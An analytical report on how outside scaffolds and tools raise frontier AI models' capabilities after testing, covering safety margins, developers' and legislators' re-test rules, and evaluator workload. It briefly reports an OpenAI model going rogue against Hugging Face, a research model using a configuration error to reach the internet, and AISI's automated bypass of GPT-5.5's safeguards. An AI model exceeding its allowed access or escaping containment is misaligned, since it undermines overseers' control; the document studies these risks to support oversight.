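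AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes separate tests with the security company Irregular on shorter hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-point gain, about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, is enough to move a model over a threshold with no change to its weights or scaffold. AISI notes that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not show the same pattern.

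At 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. An assessor can therefore afford a large budget for a single run, but has to repeat many tasks many times, while an attacker may need only one success against one target. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost tends to fall as the budget for each attempt grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A low success rate can be alarming if an attacker can afford the cost per success.

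Testing beyond an attacker's present budget also gives some protection against growth. If the price of tokens fell tenfold in a year, a 100-million-token run today would show what an attacker could do next year for the current price of a 10-million-token run. Apart from this, strong elicitation mainly reduces the shortfall.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, accepts limited elicitation where the threat is an unskilled person. For a sophisticated attacker, it calls for evaluators to use tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, refine them until further work brings little gain, and watch public leaderboards and GitHub for new methods. A government may still have private data on software flaws that would train a model better than any data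 evaluators have, so the template relies on conservative thresholds to cover that gap.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, and that publishing a model's weights puts attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators.

### Assuming the capability is there

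When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is below the threshold, a developer can classify it as above the threshold as a precaution and apply the stronger safeguards.

METR's protocol includes a rule of this kind. Suppose a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of every task, the evaluators can either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below it, with a correction for being able to stop when the result looks good.

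Ruling out a capability can take many runs. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a task less than 10% of the time, evaluators need 29 independent failures in a row. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need 299. At AISI's average cost, 29 runs come to about $290 per task and 299 runs to about $3,000.

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the set-up that the evaluators tested, not the effect of later tools. To allow for those tools, evaluators would have to adjust the score first and then check whether the interval around the adjusted score includes the threshold. METR expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place.

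If a developer assumes that a model has already crossed a threshold, no later tool can make that assumption too optimistic. The expiry time for that threshold then stops mattering, so this approach is attractive where C(t) is hard to predict.

### Sizing a margin

A developer that wants a numerical buffer can estimate how much the model's score will rise before it next has a chance to act:

margin = (expected gain per month × months to the next test) + allowance for a jump

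Suppose a developer expects a gain of 2 points a month, plans to re-test in six months, and allows another 10 points for a jump. The margin is 12 + 10 = 22 points, so with a threshold of 50% the developer should act at 28%.

With compute-equivalent gains, the terms multiply instead of adding. The table uses the range of yearly growth from the draft by Lifland and colleagues and allows for a jump with a gain of 5. An entry of 16 means the developer should act if 16 times as much effective compute would bring the model to the threshold.

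| Assumed growth in gains per year | Re-test after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 times | 9 | 16 | 50 |
| 40 times | 13 | 32 | 200 |

Nobody has a good estimate of the first term, the expected gain per month. Davidson and colleagues listed it as future research that would help in designing buffers. Past rates may also underestimate the gain for newer models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that enhancements scale much further with models that reason before answering, because users can often improve results by paying for more computation.

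METR's adjustment for months of elicitation has a related problem, since it measures the gain from one team's work while the real gain comes from everyone's. METR considers a month of failed attempts to improve a model moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But it adds that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents could later make the improvement easy.

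The developer decides how many months pass between tests, but the margin has to last until stronger safeguards are working. If a developer re-tests after six months, then spends one month on the tests and two on the safeguards, it needs a margin for nine months. If the developer has published the weights, or someone has stolen them, the margin has to last indefinitely.

The jump is the hardest term to estimate. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from the CyberSecEval 2 test, where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows (bugs that let input overwrite a program's memory). With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The single-attempt gain was 66 percentage points, so if the threshold had been 70%, a margin wide enough to cover that gain would have required action at 4%. Better elicitation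 might have found some of this gain on the test day, so strong initial testing reduces the allowance a developer needs. Adding the allowance to an average monthly gain can also count jumps twice, since the average already includes past jumps.

Developers say little about how they choose their safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 25% for its explanation of how it allows for post-training enhancements. The developer mentioned a safety buffer and said it might test more often or move its alert threshold if progress was too fast. The raters wanted to know which enhancements it had used and which forecasts the buffer was based on.

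METR's elicitation guidelines suggest a way to improve the estimates. Evaluators state that they believe the margin is sufficient. Later, another team tries to beat their score, and someone compares the projected performance with what agents can do by then. A few years of published comparisons would provide evidence on the monthly gain and the size of jumps.

### Tools that nobody has imagined

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can test only for threats they have thought of. Attackers may find a route that no evaluator considered, and models may turn out to have abilities that evaluators thought implausible.

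A margin gives some protection against unfamiliar tools because it allows for a rise in the score whatever the cause. For example, a new kind of memory that helps agents with long tasks would raise scores on existing long tasks, and a wide enough margin would cover the increase without anyone having predicted it. But this works only if the tool affects something the test measures. A margin on a written biology test is of very little use for judging what happens when somebody connects the model to laboratory robots.

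Buffers also assume that warning signs appear before danger does. Developers often look for a precursor, an easier capability that they expect a model to acquire first. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this method can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be so small that a model crosses it between tests, or the two may appear together, perhaps because one improvement in elicitation unlocks both. More frequent tests would help only in the first case. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify such assumptions, and that development stop if developers can't.

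Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations shouldn't be the main way to ensure that AI is safe. That seems right for tools that open a new route to harm, but safety margins can still be useful against better versions of familiar tools, which account for most of the measured gains so far.

The usual answer to unfamiliar threats is to watch for them after release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* separates conventional cyberattacks, which evaluators can list and test, from novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. For these, it calls for monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety argument, and an emergency plan to take the model offline. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who watch how customers use a model, and can restrict it, may need smaller safety margins. The template acknowledges that harm could come faster than the response, and that a developer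 has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

### The cost to harmless models

A wide margin triggers safeguards for many models that would never become dangerous. In the table above, the margin for tenfold growth and a six-month interval is 16. With that margin, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the developer would apply its safeguards about a year before an unenhanced model reached the threshold. Customers with legitimate work in biology or security would bear much of the burden.

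METR recommends very conservative thresholds for an initial test, and says that crossing one should often lead the developer to pause and build better tests before it invests in expensive safeguards. A false alarm then causes some delay, but not immediate spending on those safeguards. Because a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, METR calls for independent experts to examine them, in public where possible. Matching the elicitation to the attacker's skill and resources also helps, because a model that only a wealthy state could make dangerous may not need restrictions aimed at novices.

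### Tests that have run out of room

A developer can't measure how far a model is from a threshold if the model already gets nearly everything on the test right. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an early version of this problem has appeared in its shorter hacking tasks. Even with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

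AISI keeps the limit because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but the resulting scores understate what the models can do. In OpenAI's terms, the scores support a comparison but not a claim about capability. An assessor who used them to set a safety margin would start from a figure that AISI knows is too low.

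The remedy is harder tests, which AISI is developing. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, has called for tests that stay useful as capabilities advance and can show the presence as well as the absence of a serious risk. Such tests take time to build, and skilled people have to work through long tasks to establish how hard the tasks are. Until these tests exist, a developer whose test is saturated can only classify the model on a precautionary basis.

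### The next threshold

Precautionary classification removes the need for a safety margin for only one threshold. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50 on some scale for models that help novices, and another at 80 for models that can carry out an attack alone. If a model scores 45 and the developer treats it as above 50, no new tool can make that decision too lenient. But new tools may still bring the model to 80, so the developer needs tests and a margin for that threshold too. Tests built to find out whether models reach 50 may have too few hard tasks to show how close a model is to 80.

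Safeguards also need re-testing, because a developer that assumes a model is dangerous relies on them and a new scaffold can weaken them. AISI's specialists found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted the bypass automatically and kept it in place throughout a long task.

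## What the rules say about when to test again

A safety margin has to last until the next test, and when that happens depends on what obliges the developer to run one. A re-test trigger is an event or interval after which a rule requires a new assessment. Company policies and laws use five kinds of trigger, and most depend on something the developer does.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Would a stranger's new tool set it off? |
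|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer trains a model with some multiple of the compute behind the last one it assessed | No, because a tool uses no training compute |
| Elapsed time | A fixed number of months passes | No, but the next scheduled test may include the tool |
| New release | The developer launches a new or substantially changed model | No |
| Change in tools | A model gains tools or a wider kind of access | Usually only if the developer adds them |
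| Evidence | Misuse, an accident or new research suggests that the old result is wrong | Yes, if the developer hears of it and takes it seriously |

A compute trigger makes sense while a developer is training a model or its successor. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, it doubles in about three months and quadruples in about six. Once the developer freezes the weights and releases the model, effective compute stops growing, so the trigger never requires another test, however many scaffolds people build. The trigger has also become less useful for new models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to produce an answer.

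Under a fixed schedule, a new test comes due regardless of what anyone does, but it will show the effect of a new tool only if the testers connect that tool to the model. If they repeat the old set-up on the same weights, they will get roughly the old score.

### Anthropic's interval, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, required the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early method also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer below the threshold.

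Anthropic found the interval hard to keep. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, still posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted finishing its latest evaluations three days late. The other problems it admitted seem more serious. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier.

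The company then extended the interval to six months, because the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. This argument is reasonable, because a rushed test with weak prompts leaves a large shortfall, and repeating it every three months doesn't reduce the shortfall.

The 2024 version also described the retesting interval as six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements". On its face, that phrase covers scaffolds published by outsiders as well as Anthropic's own improvements. The 2024 version came closer than any later version of the policy to a scheduled check on outside tools.

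The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations couldn't yet support a precise number, and promised informal estimates of how further research would affect a model's performance. That may be an honest account of the science, but the buffer and the interval depend on each other. For a released model with fixed weights, a sixfold buffer lasts 12 × ln(6)/ln(r) months if enhancements improve the model by a factor of r each year:

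| Assumed growth in gains per year | How long a sixfold buffer lasts |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 months |
| 10 times | 9 months |
| 40 times | 6 months |

If the original test had missed nothing, a six-month interval with the buffer would have been safe at Lifland and colleagues' central estimate and borderline at their highest. After the revision, Anthropic had the six-month interval but no stated buffer.

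### Risk Reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer sets an interval for testing. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The fourth revision since then, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

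Under version 3.4, each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks from automated research and from an AI system that pursues its own goals in a high-stakes setting.

About seven months can pass before a report has to take a new scaffold into account, which is longer than "three to six months" suggests. Suppose a powerful scaffold appears the day after a report's coverage date. Anthropic can publish that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that. In the earlier worked example, a result also expired after about seven months if the assessors had missed a fivefold gain.

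The next report may not help much either. Anthropic has to document each model's capability evaluations and their results, other relevant evidence, and safeguards, but it doesn't have to run the evaluations again. It can also analyse similar models together, and in practice the newest ones get most of the attention. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, published in August, is nearly 60 pages long, and about one page covers models other than Mythos 5 and one called "Model 2". This focus makes sense if the newest models are the most dangerous, but readers are unlikely to learn from the report that an older model has become much more capable with someone's new scaffold.

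Anthropic has also committed to publishing separate analyses between reports, on two occasions:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed;
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of the two kinds above, than any model it has analysed.

The first depends on a release, so a new tool for an old model doesn't trigger it. The second depends on what Anthropic concludes about a model's risks, and it could arguably apply if Anthropic's staff connected an internal model to new tools and found it more dangerous. If a public model becomes more dangerous for the same reason, reassessment can wait until the next scheduled report. Anthropic can act sooner, and the policy includes continuing work to find ways around its safeguards, but no rule requires a new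 capability assessment.

Outside reviewers may still reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR received a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. METR's work was part of a larger assessment, so the delay doesn't show how quickly an outside body could check a single result.

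The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it with its board's approval. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the conclusions were right.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The two other policies also began with compute triggers. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to evaluate its models continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies later replaced these numerical triggers with descriptions of events.

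The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. These include new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding a major feature.

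OpenAI's framework covers new tools only when OpenAI's own decisions make them available. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, it has to consider at that point what they might do with that access. If a customer builds a much better scaffold a year later, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to test again, because OpenAI hasn't deployed anything new.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during its development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can ask for further evaluation, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision.

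In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet the new laws in California and the European Union. It has sections on reporting about models and on reviewing the framework itself, but OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation.

Events that summer led OpenAI to reconsider that foundation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how an OpenAI model went rogue while trying to complete a task and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: this incident and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI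 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed within weeks. On 7 August, the company paused internal work on the model. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI attributes the change to better evidence and doesn't mention a new tool, so the re-test seems to have uncovered a shortfall in the earlier assessment.

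OpenAI says a model meets the threshold if, "with the right tools and access", it can discover previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. The threshold therefore concerns what a model can do when somebody equips it well, which is close to C(t). But OpenAI can only judge this with the tools it knows about. If a model falls short because the right tool doesn't exist yet, it could cross the threshold once somebody builds that tool, without any change at OpenAI to prompt a reassessment.

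In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described part of a new process that makes the checks before release stricter. A model goes through a safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it, and another before it reaches outside customers. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI relies more on monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) during training, while the model's alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system matter more as it reaches more people. Monitoring continues after release and now covers OpenAI's frontier models in most internal and external settings. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring requires about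 20% extra computing.

Google DeepMind moved in the same direction. Its February 2025 revision dropped the sixfold and three-month figures and promised regular evaluation of its most powerful models. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It also tries to test models with scaffolds like those that people are likely to build, which reduces how much the tests underestimate a model at the time they are run. A model that improves because an outsider adds a tool is still the same version, so the improvement doesn't trigger a new assessment under this rule.

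| Developer | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months (2023), then 6 months (2024) | A report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | New models, and later versions with meaningful gains (2025) |
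| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | New deployments and significant changes to existing ones (2025), with a safety review at each stage (2026) |

Anyone who knew the dates and the compute used could check whether the early rules required a new test. Later rules use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "materially", and the developer decides whether a change qualifies. This lets the developer choose to retest after a change in tools that a compute count would miss.

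### When the developer adds the tools

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, is the clearest example of a developer assessing its own tools. It combined features that had mostly existed separately. It could operate a browser on a remote computer, do long web research, run commands in a terminal with restricted internet access, and read a user's data through connectors.

In the system card, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, which it had not done for any earlier product. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the classification as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards before launch. It therefore did not have to predict what the combination of tools would eventually make possible.

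The case doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because OpenAI had also trained the model to use them. The framework would also have covered the product without a change in tools, because it was a new release with new weights.

Before July 2025, outsiders could already connect OpenAI's earlier models to a browser, a search engine and a command line. The result would have been a weaker version of the product OpenAI launched that month, since OpenAI hadn't trained those models for that set of tools. But no system card covered the combination, and no policy required one. OpenAI assessed the combination when it launched the product, possibly well after the first user had put the same parts together.

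The unofficial Google Calendar connector is a lower-stakes example of the same pattern. Anthropic could examine its own version before launch, but it had no comparable opportunity to examine the unofficial one, which was already on GitHub.

This asymmetry is reasonable because a developer knows what it is about to launch and can delay it, but can't delay what other people upload. Thousands of new connectors are appearing, and a rule that treated each one as a trigger would require constant testing, mostly of harmless tools. A workable rule would have to pick out the few that matter, such as those that provide a general ability or control physical equipment. None of the three companies has published a list of such tools.

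### The European Union

European law comes closest to requiring new tests when outside tools appear. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (in practice, the most capable ones). These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, a provider can show compliance by signing the voluntary code of practice. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

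A provider that signs the code writes a report on each such model for the EU's AI Office, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, for instance through further training, access to additional tools, or more computing power for each answer;
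- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- serious incidents or near misses, including some that involve a similar model;
- developments that undermine the validity of the earlier evaluations.

A new third-party scaffold could fit the first, second or fourth example, even if the provider had no part in it. So on paper, a provider that learns that outsiders have made its model far better at hacking must reconsider its assessment.

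The rule is weaker in practice because the provider has to know about the scaffold and makes the first judgment on whether the change is material. The deadline is also looser for changes that come from outside, since the provider only has to update the report within a reasonable time. If the provider changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

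The code also calls for providers to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. One exception covers a model whose capabilities, behaviour and "affordances" (roughly, the tools, access and settings that determine how it can act) haven't changed since the last report. Counting newly available tools as a change in affordances seems to fit the purpose of the rule better than ignoring them, since the code lists additional tools among the reasons for an update. A provider might still argue that a connector written by somebody else changes nothing about the model it sells.

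Between full assessments, providers also run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves. These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or affordances. A provider could therefore set a trigger based on tools, such as re-testing whenever a public scaffold outperforms its internal one by a certain margin, but the code doesn't require this.

The rules on the first test may matter as much as the triggers for retesting. Providers have to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Their test setup must also match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use, including those already in use with similar models. If a good browser tool exists when a model is released, the provider should test with it. A tool that appears later falls under the update rule.

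### Who counts as a modifier

Under European law, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties for the modification. The main test in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

If a company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations (the individual calculations that make up training), anyone modifying the model would need to use more than 10²⁵ to cross the threshold. Building a connector or a scaffold uses no training operations, even if the scaffold doubles the model's score on a set of hacking tasks.

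Many people who do retrain a model also fall far below the threshold. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the extra training behind an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. For Toolformer it cost about 0.1% as much, less than 1/300 of what the threshold requires.

A high threshold protects hobbyists and small companies from duties they couldn't carry out. Yohei Nakajima could hardly have produced a systemic-risk assessment for BabyAGI. But compute measures the effort put into a change, which is a poor guide to how much the change affects a model's capabilities. The toolmaker has no duty to assess the model, so the job stays with the original provider, who may not know the tool exists.

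### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that fines can reach $1 million per violation, although it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

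A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, and must review the framework at least once a year.

The trigger in SB 53 is a developer's release of a new model or of a version it has modified. A scaffold built by someone else doesn't count as such a release. The law's annual review covers the developer's framework and doesn't require new tests of models already on the market. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a report doesn't by itself require them to test the model again.

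The law may have more effect by making developers' promises enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to re-testing every six months, or whenever a new tool meets some criterion, breaking that commitment could violate the law. This strengthens specific promises, but also gives developers a reason to avoid making them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the California model, in which developers publish a framework and report on new models and safety incidents. Developers will therefore report incidents to another authority, but the Act does not separately require them to test again when new outside tools appear.

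### Evidence from use

For most outside tools, then, the remaining trigger for retesting is evidence that something has gone wrong, such as Anthropic's discovery of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in 2025.

Evidence of real use is the only trigger that doesn't require anyone to guess which tools matter, because investigators can examine a set-up that somebody built and used. But it comes late. By the time Anthropic noticed the campaign, the group had already targeted about 30 organisations.

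Faster monitoring shortens the delay in some cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI designed its new system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and to pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that examine the model's tool use and reasoning. But an alert concerns one user or one agent. It leads to a re-test only if someone asks whether the same set-up would make the model dangerous when others use it, and the published description of the system doesn't include that question as a routine step.

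A developer that has published a model's weights has no traffic to monitor, so it depends on researchers, governments or victims to report what people have done with the model.

### How firm the promises are

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a rough idea of how reliable the company policies are. Six researchers at SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

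Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers found that some developers had weakened their commitments when they revised a framework, without clearly explaining why. They also found many vague phrases, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", attached to important decisions, including decisions to pause development.

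They expect developers to check safeguards throughout a model's life, because better scaffolding can change the threat even if the model's own capabilities stay the same. A policy that bases retesting only on compute and releases does not meet that standard.

The scores are based on what developers' documents say, not on what developers do. A developer can earn credit for promising a fixed testing interval even if its tests are late, and one that tests constantly without promising to may get none. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they looked more at whether commitments existed than at how good they were, and that scoring involved judgment. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3 of its policy, so it reflects the old six-month rule and not the Risk Reports.

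Some proposals would take these decisions away from developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, advocated similar steps across the industry.

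An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could see incident reports and internal tests as they come in, without waiting up to seven months for a published report. The evidence trigger would then be faster and depend less on the developer's own judgment. This access would help least with scaffolds that people run privately on published weights, because the company has no records of them.

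## Whether re-testing can keep pace

Requiring more re-tests helps only if somebody has time to run them. Researchers have published the computing cost of a set of tests, and large AI companies can easily afford it. Skilled people's time is scarcer, and there are far fewer figures on it.

### The cost of one assessment

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on the leaderboard's nine tests, which cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. A single test could take weeks if its tasks ran one after another, so the team spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours.

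Using a later copy of the same data, Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on the whole set at roughly $800, but the most expensive run of GAIA cost $2,829. The leaderboard tried each combination of model and scaffold only once. At the median price, running a model five times in each of three scaffolds would cost about $12,000. None of these tests covers hacking, where AISI's longer runs averaged about $10 each.

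One person can also manage many runs. Starace, an independent researcher, completed 5,907 of the 6,255 runs he planned for his comparison of scaffolds.

The work people do before and after the runs is harder to speed up. METR's staff spent about two to three engineer-weeks improving each of the scaffolds for OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Every other model in that study got the same scaffold with minor changes at most, so METR treated its results as lower bounds.

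Test software also needs maintenance. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built their shared system. While they were testing, OpenAI removed an option from its interface, which broke several scaffolds. After paying for the runs, they also discovered that one scaffold had been leaking answers to the agent, and they had to discard its results.

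Evaluators also have to check what the scores mean, and OpenAI asks them to review samples every time for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks. It says a separate harness for each task and system would be the ideal way to draw out a model's full ability, but calls this "currently impractical".

Outside evaluators often have little time for any of this. Until recently, they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Even with the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, an evaluator who spent METR's two to three weeks on the scaffold would have only one or two weeks left for everything else.

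### A year of re-testing

The numbers in this example are assumptions. A developer has six models in use and tests each for three risks: hacking, biological weapons, and escape from human control. Each test takes three evaluator-weeks, a little more than METR's scaffold tuning took. One round takes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 evaluator-weeks, and four rounds a year take 216.

If outsiders publish 120 new scaffolds a year and the developer tests every one in the same way, the testing takes 120 × 54 = 6,480 evaluator-weeks a year. The last column of the table assumes that a full-time evaluator works 46 weeks a year.

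| What the developer tests | Evaluator-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| All models every quarter | 216 | 5 |
| All models every month | 648 | 14 |
| The 12 most promising new scaffolds | 648 | 14 |
| All 120 new scaffolds | 6,480 | 141 |
| Every pair of the 120 scaffolds | 385,560 | 8,382 |

The figure of 120 is invented but seems to be the right order of magnitude. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents at a command line, had 50 agents on its leaderboard at launch in October 2025. In the next three and a half months, Ndzomga counted 51 more, spread over 17 types of scaffold new to the leaderboard. At that rate, this one leaderboard would gain about 58 new types a year.

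Three weeks per test may be too high a figure for a developer that has already built its test environment. It is too low for a full laboratory trial, since the last three rounds at Ginkgo took two months. Changing the figure scales every row of the table equally, so testing every scaffold still takes 30 times as much work as testing every quarter.

Quarterly re-tests therefore look feasible for a company with a handful of models. Five evaluators is a small team, and so is ten or fifteen if that estimate is low. Testing every addition with the same care is not feasible, and testing combinations of additions is even less so. Quarterly tests can still leave a powerful new scaffold unexamined for three months, and someone has to decide which of the 120 additions are worth three weeks of work.

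### When testing stopped in 2026

The example assumes that tests can always go ahead. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop some of their work because the models or the test environments weren't safe enough. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and has since resumed them.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code, and that raising its security standards had caused great cost and delay.

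The September pause was broader. After one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, the company halted training, evaluation and inference (running a model to get output) with tools for its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also reports that the halt covered evaluation. Testing an agent for dangerous capabilities requires tools, so OpenAI could not have run such tests on these models during the pause.

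OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't mention evaluations separately in its statement, but they presumably resumed too, since they depend on inference. The company now bars internet access during frontier-model training.

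Eleven days is only about an eighth of a quarter, so this pause alone would not ruin a quarterly schedule. But its cause could easily recur. Good elicitation means giving a model strong tools, long runs and few safeguards, and an escape does the most damage under those same conditions. Developers that test more thoroughly therefore have to put more resources into containment.

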